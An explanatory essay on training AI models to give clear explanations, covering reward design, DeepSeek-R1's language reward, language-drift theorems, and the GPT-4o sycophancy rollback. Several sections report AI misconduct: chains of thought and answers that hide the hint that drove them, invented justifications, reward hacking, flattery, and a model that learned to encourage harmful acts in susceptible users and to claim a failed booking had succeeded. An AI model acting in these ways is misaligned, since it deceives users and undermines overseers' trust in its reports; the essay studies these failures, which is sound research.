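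An explanation that satisfies three of the four criteria would receive a *q* of 0.75, though the developer could weight some criteria more heavily. The explanation "Order-4 orbit mod 10, zero-residue exponent, hence 1" would fail at least the first criterion.

Rubrics make the developer's idea of clarity explicit, so other people can criticize it. But the policy can also learn from the criteria what to imitate. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* tentatively suggests that a model can often tell when it is writing for the rubric instead of giving what it would otherwise consider a good answer, and that this habit may spread to tasks without rubrics. The commenter's objection about welcome falsehoods also applies here, since a false explanation could define its terms, use consistent names and get a perfect score.

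People also disagree about what makes a good explanation, and a single score can't show this disagreement. *Translate Policy to Language* trains models to explain the behavior of other AI agents, using scores from language models as noisy substitutes for human judgments. It represents each explanation's reward as a probability distribution over possible scores. Under mild assumptions, there is a proven limit on how much this distribution can differ from that of people's true judgments. Such a distribution could distinguish an explanation that everyone finds passable from one that experts love and beginners can't follow, even when the average scores are equal.

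The listener's later success is the most direct measure of whether an explanation was useful. The score could be how much better the listener does on new problems than a listener that received no explanation. Without this comparison, the policy would get credit for what the listener already knew. The policy also shouldn't be able to predict these problems, or it might learn to put their answers in its explanation.

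*Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* gives a formula for how an explanation should change a listener's beliefs. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and an explanation *e*,

P(y | x, e) = [P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)] · P(y | x).

On the right, P(y | x) is the probability the listener assigned to the answer before reading the explanation. The fraction, which the post calls the explanatory multiplier, measures how much more likely this explanation is when *y* is the true answer than overall.

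Powers of 7 can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so suppose a listener starts by assigning each a 25% chance of being the last digit of 7^100. It assigns an explanation that lists the whole cycle of last digits a probability of 0.5 if the true answer is 1 and 0.05 if it is any of the others. The explanation's overall probability is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1625. The multiplier is 0.5 / 0.1625, or about 3.1, which raises the listener's confidence in the right answer, 1, from 25% to 77%. A vague statement that the digits follow a pattern would be equally likely whatever the answer was, so its multiplier is 1 and the listener stays at 25%. The multiplier therefore captures much of what makes an explanation checkable. The training score should use the listener's confidence in the known right answer, because using its confidence in whatever answer the policy gave would reward persuasive mistakes.

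The listener could also try to predict the model's own behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outside person or program predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose a model says that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If this is true, the explanation is excellent, even though the rule is a poor one. This score can reward faithfulness. For example, if the model had only memorized the answer to 7^100 and got 7^102 wrong, its explanation of the four-digit cycle would lose credit.

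Training could also target people's actual decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models whose explanations include practical advice on what to look for in a text, such as informal idioms and personal details.

If Kernion is right about Claude's style, a capable model listener may reward prose that people can't follow. A weaker listener may not solve this. Another commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy* warns against training Claude Fable to explain things to Haiku, a smaller Claude model, because weak models misunderstand things differently from people who lack context. A developer would first need to check that the listener fails to use the same explanations that people fail to use.

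### Dividing credit between turns

If training gives a whole conversation one score based on its final result, every reply gets the same credit, including unclear ones. For example, the policy might give an opaque explanation of 7^100, then a clear one after the listener asks what it means. If the listener then solves the next problem, training reinforces the opaque explanation as much as the clear one.

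Alternatively, the developer can measure the listener's chance of success after every reply and reward each reply by how much it raises that chance. If the chance starts at 25%, rises to 30% after the opaque reply and reaches 90% after the clear one, the opaque reply gets a reward of 0.05 and the clear reply 0.60. When the listener is a model, the developer can test a copy after each turn without disturbing the original conversation. A human listener, however, would learn something from the test itself.

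This method is unfair to clarifying questions. If the policy first asks how much mathematics the listener knows, the listener's chance of success stays at 25% and the question earns nothing, even if it makes the next explanation much better. Reinforcement learning has a standard remedy, which is to give each turn part of the credit for later gains:

G_t = Δ_t + γΔ_(t+1) + γ²Δ_(t+2) + …

Here Δ_t is the improvement after turn *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the credit for later improvements. If γ is 0.9 and the next reply takes the listener from 25% to 90%, the clarifying question gets 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. But the opaque reply in the first conversation now gets 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.59, which is almost the same.

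The formula doesn't distinguish a useful question from a bad explanation that the listener helped fix. To separate them, training has to compare each reply with other replies the policy could have given at the same point. If the policy could have explained clearly without asking, that explanation would have scored 0.65. If it would have had to guess at the listener's level, the average score might be much lower, and the question would score higher. CollabLLM estimates a reply's value by simulating how the conversation might continue, which makes the comparison possible but adds computation, since each reply needs several simulated conversations.

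### How it differs from existing training

Training on conversational feedback would borrow from both RLHF and verifiable-reward training.

| | RLHF | Verifiable-reward training | Conversational feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | People, then a reward model that predicts their choices | A program | A program or judge for the answer, and a user, judge or listener for the explanation |
| What they judge | Which answer people prefer overall | Whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests | Whether the answer is right and how well the explanation served the listener |
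| When | After a complete answer | After a complete answer | During the conversation, at its end or after a new problem |
| What the policy can exploit | A taste for long or agreeable answers | Gaps and mistakes in the check | Gaps in the check, a simulated user's quirks, answers leaked to the listener and prose that only models can follow |

Developers already combine training methods. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reasoning models trained heavily with verifiable rewards still undergo a lot of RLHF. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) proposes a method in between these two, in which models produce a long chain of thought and a reward model provides the reward. The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts and reward model. Conversational feedback would probably be another part of such a mixture, since many tasks involve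 no explanation.

### Combining clarity with correctness

The formula in step 6 determines what happens when clarity and correctness conflict. The simplest choice is to add them,

r = c + wq,

where *w* is the weight that the developer gives to clarity. Take one answer that is right but opaque, with *q* = 0.3, and another that is wrong but clear, with *q* = 0.9. The right answer earns 1 + 0.3w and the wrong one earns 0.9w. The wrong answer wins once 0.6w is greater than 1, which happens when *w* exceeds about 1.67.

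A correctness gate multiplies the two parts, so that clarity counts only when the answer is right:

r = c(1 + wq).

| Weight *w* | Right but opaque, either formula | Wrong but clear, added | Wrong but clear, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0 |

Adding the scores instead of using the gate can reinforce wrong answers, even if the developer keeps *w* below 1 so that no wrong answer can beat a right one. This is because GRPO reinforces every answer that scores above the group's average, not only the best one. Suppose *w* is 1 and the policy writes four answers: one right but unclear, one wrong but clear, and two wrong and unclear. The clear answer has *q* = 0.9 and the unclear ones have *q* = 0.3. The rewards are then 1.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.7. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the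 clear wrong answer a score of +0.47, so training makes it more likely. Under the gate, the rewards are 1.3, 0, 0 and 0, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58, however clear it is.

When every answer is wrong, the gate provides no information about clarity, because all the rewards are zero and so are all the GRPO scores. This will happen most on hard problems, where people may need explanations most. Even occasional correct answers may not be enough for the model to learn. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) found that models failed to learn a substantial share of hard problems even when some of their attempts were correct, and that existing optimization and sampling techniques didn't fix this.

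The gate also gives a clear admission of failure the same zero as a confident mistake. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that models learn never to give up when training cannot reward them for reporting that they are stuck. A gate could cause the same problem in explanations. The developer could give partial credit for "I couldn't solve this, and here is where I got stuck", but the credit would have to be small enough that the model still attempts the problem.

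When every answer is right, the difficulty is that the weight stops working. Each reward is 1 + wq_i. The mean is 1 + w times the mean of the clarity scores, and the standard deviation is *w* times their standard deviation. GRPO's score is therefore

A_i = w(q_i − mean of q) / (w × standard deviation of q) = (q_i − mean of q) / (standard deviation of q).

The *w* cancels, just as the size of a length penalty does. It also cancels when the developer adds the scores, because the two formulas give the same result for right answers. Cautiously setting the weight to 0.01 has almost exactly the same effect as setting it to 2.

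The size of the differences in clarity cancels too. If four right answers have clarity scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, they receive about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 give the same result, although differences that small could easily be noise from the listener. Leaving out the division, as Clark and colleagues did in their experiment with length, restores the effect of both *w* and the size of the differences.

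In groups that mix right and wrong answers, the weight *w* does matter, and setting it too high can penalize correct work. Suppose one answer is right but opaque (*q* = 0.3), two are right and clear (*q* = 0.9) and one is wrong. With *w* = 2, the gated rewards are 1.6, 2.8, 2.8 and 0, and the mean is 1.8. The opaque answer's reward is below the mean, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct. In this group, that happens whenever *w* is above about 1.11. If the policy can solve some harder problems only in its opaque style, training could reduce its accuracy, a loss known as a legibility tax.

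Outside mathematics and code, *c* is often a judge's estimate of whether an answer is right, and a clear explanation can raise that estimate. Suppose the judge gives the clear wrong answer a 0.7 chance of being right and the opaque right answer only 0.5. With *w* = 2, the gated rewards are 0.7 × 2.8 = 1.96 for the wrong answer and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for the right one. Clarity raises the wrong answer's reward through both the judge's estimate and *q*.

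The gate can fail even if the judge rates the right answer as more likely to be correct. If the estimates were 0.7 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, the rewards would be 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 and 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.40. The wrong answer would still earn more, as it would for any *w* above about 0.83. Once *c* can take values between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can keep part of its reward, and enough clarity can make up for a lower estimated chance of being right.

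Answer keys can also be wrong. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* recounts that the research group Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that experts had reviewed. Under the gate, a correct and clearly explained answer to one of those problems could receive no reward.

Even with a perfect answer key, *c* would be 1 for a right answer with a smooth but invalid explanation. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a verifier could reach an unambiguous answer from a model's reasoning, and found that rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee this. A developer could use such a measure as part of *q* by giving the listener the explanation without its final answer and checking whether the listener reaches the same answer.

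The developer could also show the correctness judge only the final answer, so that good prose can't sway it, and let the listener judge the explanation. This works when the answer is a digit or a date. But if someone asks whether to refinance a mortgage, the reasons are much of the answer, and the correctness judge can't assess it without reading them.

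## Rewarding readable text directly: DeepSeek-R1 and language drift

The easiest way to reward clarity is to compute a score from the text itself, without a listener, judge or rating. A program might count the words in the wrong language, or measure how evenly a passage spreads its information. The Chinese company DeepSeek took the first approach after one of its models learned to reason in a mixture of English and Chinese.

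### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO directly on a base model, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates example answers. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the reasoning and answer between the right markers. It did not depend on how readable the reasoning was. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew much longer, and DeepSeek found them hard to read. Some switched languages partway through.

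R1-Zero had a KL penalty, but it limited drift only loosely. Its coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value that Clark and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement.

For R1, DeepSeek first had the base model imitate thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward:

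R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

A 200-word chain of thought with 30 Chinese words in an English conversation would score 170/200, or 0.85. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward whether or not the answer was correct, so a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English still earned a full point for language. A correct answer earned a point for accuracy, so the language reward alone could not lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

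To test how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. The reward kept language consistency steady, with comparable mathematics scores and slightly worse coding scores. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway, reasoning that people prefer the more readable output.

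This is the most direct evidence from a major developer that a readability reward can be added with little loss in performance, but it concerns one small model and a very crude measure. "Order-4 orbit mod 10, zero-residue exponent, hence 1" is hard to follow but would get a perfect score because it is all English.

The scores of the full-size models are harder to interpret:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after imitating examples | R1 after adding the language reward | Final R1 |
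|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |

Training the model to imitate conversational reasoning came with a drop of almost 19 points on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training more than reversed the drop, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and on CNMO, a Chinese competition. Each stage changed several things at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much of any loss came from making the reasoning readable.

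For general requests, DeepSeek used a reward model to score the helpfulness of R1's final answer alone, to interfere as little as possible with the chain of thought. DeepSeek used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

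### Spreading information evenly

A more refined measure comes from psycholinguistics. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it, so predictable words have low surprisal. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, people prefer to spread surprisal fairly evenly through what they say. This would explain why they tend to keep the optional "that" before a clause that is hard to predict, since the extra word makes the start of the clause less surprising. The length penalty in Clark and colleagues' experiment made a model drop "that" almost everywhere. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to train models to follow a more human pattern.

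They started from a public collection of about 60,000 pairs of answers, in which a reward model had already marked the better answer of each pair. Their method trains the policy until the better answer also has the higher score for evenness:

r = β[α · U_global − (1 − α) · U_local].

U_global is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities across the whole answer. U_local is the average of |a − 2b + c| over each run of three successive tokens, where a, b and c are their surprisals. A steady climb of 1, 2, 3 gives 0, while a spike of 1, 5, 1 gives 8. The constant β sets the scale, and α sets the balance between the two measures and worked best at 0.25.

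The formula rewards variation over the answer as a whole and penalizes only sudden local changes. Li and Xu point out that a speech may reasonably open with easy greetings and go on to dense material. When they used evenness across the whole answer as the only reward for a Mistral model, its answers grew to almost five times their original length, probably because long stretches of nonsense lower the standard deviation.

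An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the full formula did about as well as one trained with SimPO, an established method that rewards the average log-probability of the preferred answer. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, Li and Xu's model had a length-corrected win rate of 49.0% with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 51.9% for SimPO. With a Llama model as the judge, it won 63.2% of comparisons, and SimPO won 60.8%. All the judges were language models, and nobody tested whether people found the answers easier to follow.

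Li and Xu did test the optional "that", using sentences from recorded telephone calls. Their model favored the smoother choice in 21.5% of cases, compared with 17.8% for the model without preference training. In most of its errors, it favored "that" where the sentence flowed better without it, whereas the length penalty produced the opposite habit.

One weakness of this reward is that it uses the policy's own probabilities. After a model has written "verified red" three times, it may assign the phrase a fairly high probability, even though a new reader would still find it confusing. Training can also raise the score by changing the model's predictions instead of its writing. Probabilities from a fixed model of human prose would be safer, but they still wouldn't measure whether the explanation is correct.

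### The theorems on language drift

DeepSeek's slight loss on coding raises the question of whether readable reasoning must always cost some accuracy. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that it must, at least for the chain of thought. They treat a model π as a distribution over pairs of a chain of thought *z* and an answer *y*, given a prompt *x*. They compare it with P_human, an idealized distribution of what people would write, and define language drift as

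LD(π) = average over prompts of D_KL(P_human(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x)).

D_KL, the divergence used in the KL penalty, is large in this direction when people might well write something that the model almost never would. Nobody can calculate P_human, so the definition is a tool for proofs.

The proofs assume that texts have a limited length and that every possible text has some probability, however tiny, under both P_human and the model. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A training run is any sequence of models whose average reward never falls. For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of examples, it is any sequence whose fit to the examples never gets worse. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems:

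1. Verifiable-reward training permits unlimited drift.
2. Supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit on drift.
3. For any limit on drift in verifiable-reward training, some looser limit allows a higher reward.

The proof of Theorem 1 uses a hypothetical model that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Blending increasing amounts of this model into the original never lowers the reward, and the drift grows without bound. So a right-or-wrong reward would not stop such a model from emerging, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that training would produce it. The framework also leaves out the KL penalty. The limit on drift in Theorem 2 depends on the examples and the starting model, and could be very high. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

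Theorem 3 seems to threaten clear explanations. The best possible policy always gives the right answer, so it gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. But people sometimes give wrong answers, and the divergence is infinite when the model gives zero probability to something people might write. A perfect score therefore means infinite divergence, and a model with finite divergence can always gain some reward by moving a little closer to the best policy.

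The trouble is that this argument works even if the reasoning stays the same. Suppose that people and a model write identical chains of thought about the last digit of 7^100. People slip at the end and give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the model gives the right answer with probability *a*. If the model's mistakes are of the same kinds as people's, its drift is

0.9 · ln(0.9 / a) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / (1 − a)).

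| Model's accuracy | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

In the theorem, being right more often than people counts as a form of language drift. The drift therefore grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the wording of the reasoning has not changed.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still matters on problems that people struggle to solve. Human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers on these problems, so a model that kept the human reasoning but gave right answers would have to be using the words to mean something else.

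This reply overlooks a third possibility, that the model writes new and correct reasoning in ordinary prose. That text would also be far from what people would have written, because they hadn't found the solution, but it could be as readable as a good textbook. The definition of drift doesn't distinguish new ideas from unreadable writing.

The theorem also doesn't measure how much reward a model loses by staying readable. A looser drift limit allows a higher reward, but the difference may be tiny. In the example above, a model with a drift limit of 1.06 could still be right 99.9999% of the time. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steep the trade-off is, and they have not yet tested Theorem 3 experimentally. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with the theorem, but DeepSeek found comparable mathematics scores and only a slight loss on coding.

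### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller's experiments address a different claim, that drift appears when a model has to discover new behavior but not when it can draw on existing behavior. They trained three small base models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each model, they did five runs of supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and five runs of a GRPO variant.

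The problems were much less novel for Qwen than for Llama and Gemma. Before training, Qwen often gave the right answer but then kept inventing more questions, so its last answer was wrong. Learning to stop accounted for about two-thirds of its improvement from 20% to 79%. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems before training, and reinforcement learning raised their scores only to 23% and 12%.

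To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models read each fragment without the question and guessed the answer that the original model had given. The test measured whether a reader could predict the conclusion from the partial reasoning, even if that conclusion was wrong.

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. The area between the legibility curves was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma, and almost zero (+0.02) for Qwen. The pattern held across versions with similar accuracy. In one example, a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

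This fits the hypothesis, but the three models differ in more than their familiarity with the task, and only one of them represented the familiar case. The test also used language models as readers. A confused argument can be as hard to predict as one in strange language, so the test doesn't separate bad reasoning from bad prose. None of the small models produced anything like the fragment "Ear illusions", which Sullivan and Koller quote from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.

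They then used the other runs of the same model as readers. For both Llama and Gemma, the runs trained with reinforcement learning understood one another less well than the fine-tuned runs did, which suggests that each had drifted in a different way. So a developer choosing a model to act as the listener can't assume that one with the same starting point and training data will be able to follow the policy's reasoning.

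### Whether the trade-off reaches the final answer

In Sullivan and Koller's framework, the answer is the thing that a program checks, such as a number. There is no separate explanation for the user. Adding one, *e*, written after the reasoning and the answer, gives

π(z, y, e | x) = π(z, y | x) · π(e | x, z, y).

A right-or-wrong reward depends only on π(z, y | x), the part that produces the reasoning and the answer. A developer could require the explanation to read exactly as a person would have written it without lowering the highest possible reward, because the model could reason in any way and then explain the result in plain English. So Theorem 3 gives no reason to think that a clear final explanation must reduce accuracy. The argument behind Theorem 1 still applies to the explanation, because a reward for right answers does nothing to keep it readable either.

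In practice, the reasoning and the explanation aren't fully separate. The same parameters produce both, so training one can change the other, and a legibility tax could appear even though it isn't mathematically necessary. Some models also work out part of the answer in the text that the user reads, so restricting its wording also restricts their reasoning.

### Readable answers that misreport the reasoning

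If a model can reason one way and explain another, its explanation may be clear but unfaithful to its reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested the faithfulness of chains of thought by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

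Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then compared the chain of thought with the answer a user would see in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. A program searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

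| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most candid chains of thought of all 12 models, at 89.9%, yet in 92.5% of cases it mentioned the hint only there and not in its answer.

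The 55.4% overstates how often users would read a false explanation. For the models that omitted hints most often, the visible answer in most of these cases was just a letter, with no explanation. Keyword matching is also crude, since "pattern" and "source" can easily appear in a long chain of thought for other reasons.

However, some answers did contain invented explanations. For a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its chain of thought that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. It then followed the hint and chose D. In the visible answer, it justified D by stating that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which contains a lower concentration of the minerals that encrust catheters. Young found nothing about this mechanism in the chain of thought. The explanation is easy to follow, but a reader could not tell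 from it that the answer came from a hint.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its chain of thought. The study classes this explanation as leaving out the real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it without saying so. For example, a model might write that 100 is one more than a multiple of 4, which would make the last digit of 7^100 a 7, but then give the correct answer of 1.

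Chains of thought are probably more reliable on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and a model seldom needs it for a multiple-choice question with a hint attached. But once a model has chosen its answer, it doesn't need the explanation it writes afterwards, even if the problem was hard.

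Rewarding the chain of thought itself for readability also risks teaching a model to write reasoning that looks good but no longer reveals what the model is doing.

A reward computed from the final text would have no basis for penalizing DeepSeek-R1's explanation of dilute urine. A correctness gate would have given the explanation no reward, but only because its answer, D, was wrong.

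## Rewarding users' reactions: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A score computed from the text alone can't show whether an explanation helped anyone. Readers can supply some of that information, and chatbots already collect it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these ratings. OpenAI withdrew that version within days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas.

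### What changed in the update

OpenAI explained the incident twice, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on May 2, in the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch a year earlier. For each update, the company tests many small changes to training separately, combines them in a single model and evaluates the result. The training includes reinforcement learning with several rewards, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weights of these rewards shape the model's behavior as much as the choice of rewards does.

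The April update included newer data and changes to how ChatGPT used feedback and memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

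OpenAI has not published the rewards or their weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to quit a job to sell an untested product. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *v* and the primary reward has weight 1 − *v*, the total reward is 0.8 − 0.4*v* for the candid answer and 0.6 + 0.3*v* for the flattering one. The flattering answer gets the higher total once *v* exceeds about 0.29. Two changes that each shifted 0.15 of the weight to ratings would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would raise *v* to 0.30, enough to favor the flattering answer.

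The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second, it was more careful about the cause, writing that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much, because OpenAI described no comparison with a model trained without them.

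### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, has experts try it out and checks its safety, mostly against malicious users. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The April model generally did well on the fixed tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the release tests measured it. The company released the model because it gave more weight to the test results than to the experts' impressions.

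The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this problem because it measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model. If training with thumbs-ups works, the new model should get more of them whether or not its answers have improved. To detect it, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery would not raise, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

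OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to experts' impressions, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. It planned to collect and use feedback differently, with a heavy weight on long-term satisfaction, but did not say that it would stop training on ratings. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better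 target, because people can come to regret advice they liked at first, though they can remain satisfied with a wrong explanation for years.

### What a rating measures

A rating records whether the user was satisfied, which can differ from whether they understood the answer and whether it was true. In the earlier question about the last digit of 7^100, which is 1, a user who is convinced that it is 7 may give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees. Another may like a smooth but vague reply that the digits follow a pattern, and then be unable to find the last digit of 3^51. A third may understand a reply that lists the full cycle of digits, but give it a thumbs-down because they wanted only the answer.

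*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why feedback can be misleading. People like to have their views confirmed, they rate answers before the consequences arrive, and they can't see everything the model did. Some may also deliberately reward harmful behavior. What users can't see or don't know matters especially for explanations, because people usually ask for one when they don't know enough to judge it.

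### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta published figures for what happens as the weight on users' reactions increases. The researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one, and trained a reward model to predict them.

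The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. Any problems that followed therefore came more from what hearts measure than from a failure to predict them.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The versions differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

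| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences and is averaged over replies in general. So the aggressive version earned a few more hearts but became less helpful overall, at least by the annotators' standards.

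The main visible change was a more cheerful tone, while replies stayed about the same length. The goodbyes appeared because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user typing gibberish.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. Some of the dropped questions were stock phrases such as "How can I help you further?", and losing those matters little. But a model that explains things needs to ask what the reader already knows, and a reward that discourages questions makes it less likely to do so. The reward model also penalized some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the data hardly helped, so Han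 and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset these penalties.

They suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which resembles the correctness gate, but they did not test this. It might well stop the needless goodbyes. However, a high helpfulness score only means that annotators would probably like the answer, so a false explanation that appeals to them could still pass.

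### Learning which users to flatter

In November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had shown that rewarding users' reactions could have much worse effects. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings, using KTO, a method that can learn from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs.

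The researchers first assumed that every user would reward bad behavior. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, agree with extreme political views and tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Users rewarded the false report about the booking because they could not see the error message.

Not everyone who seeks support wants encouragement in harmful behavior, so Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the simplest case, a model that is candid with everyone pleases 98 users in 100, but one that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100, so training favors learning the difference.

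The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped claiming success and learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

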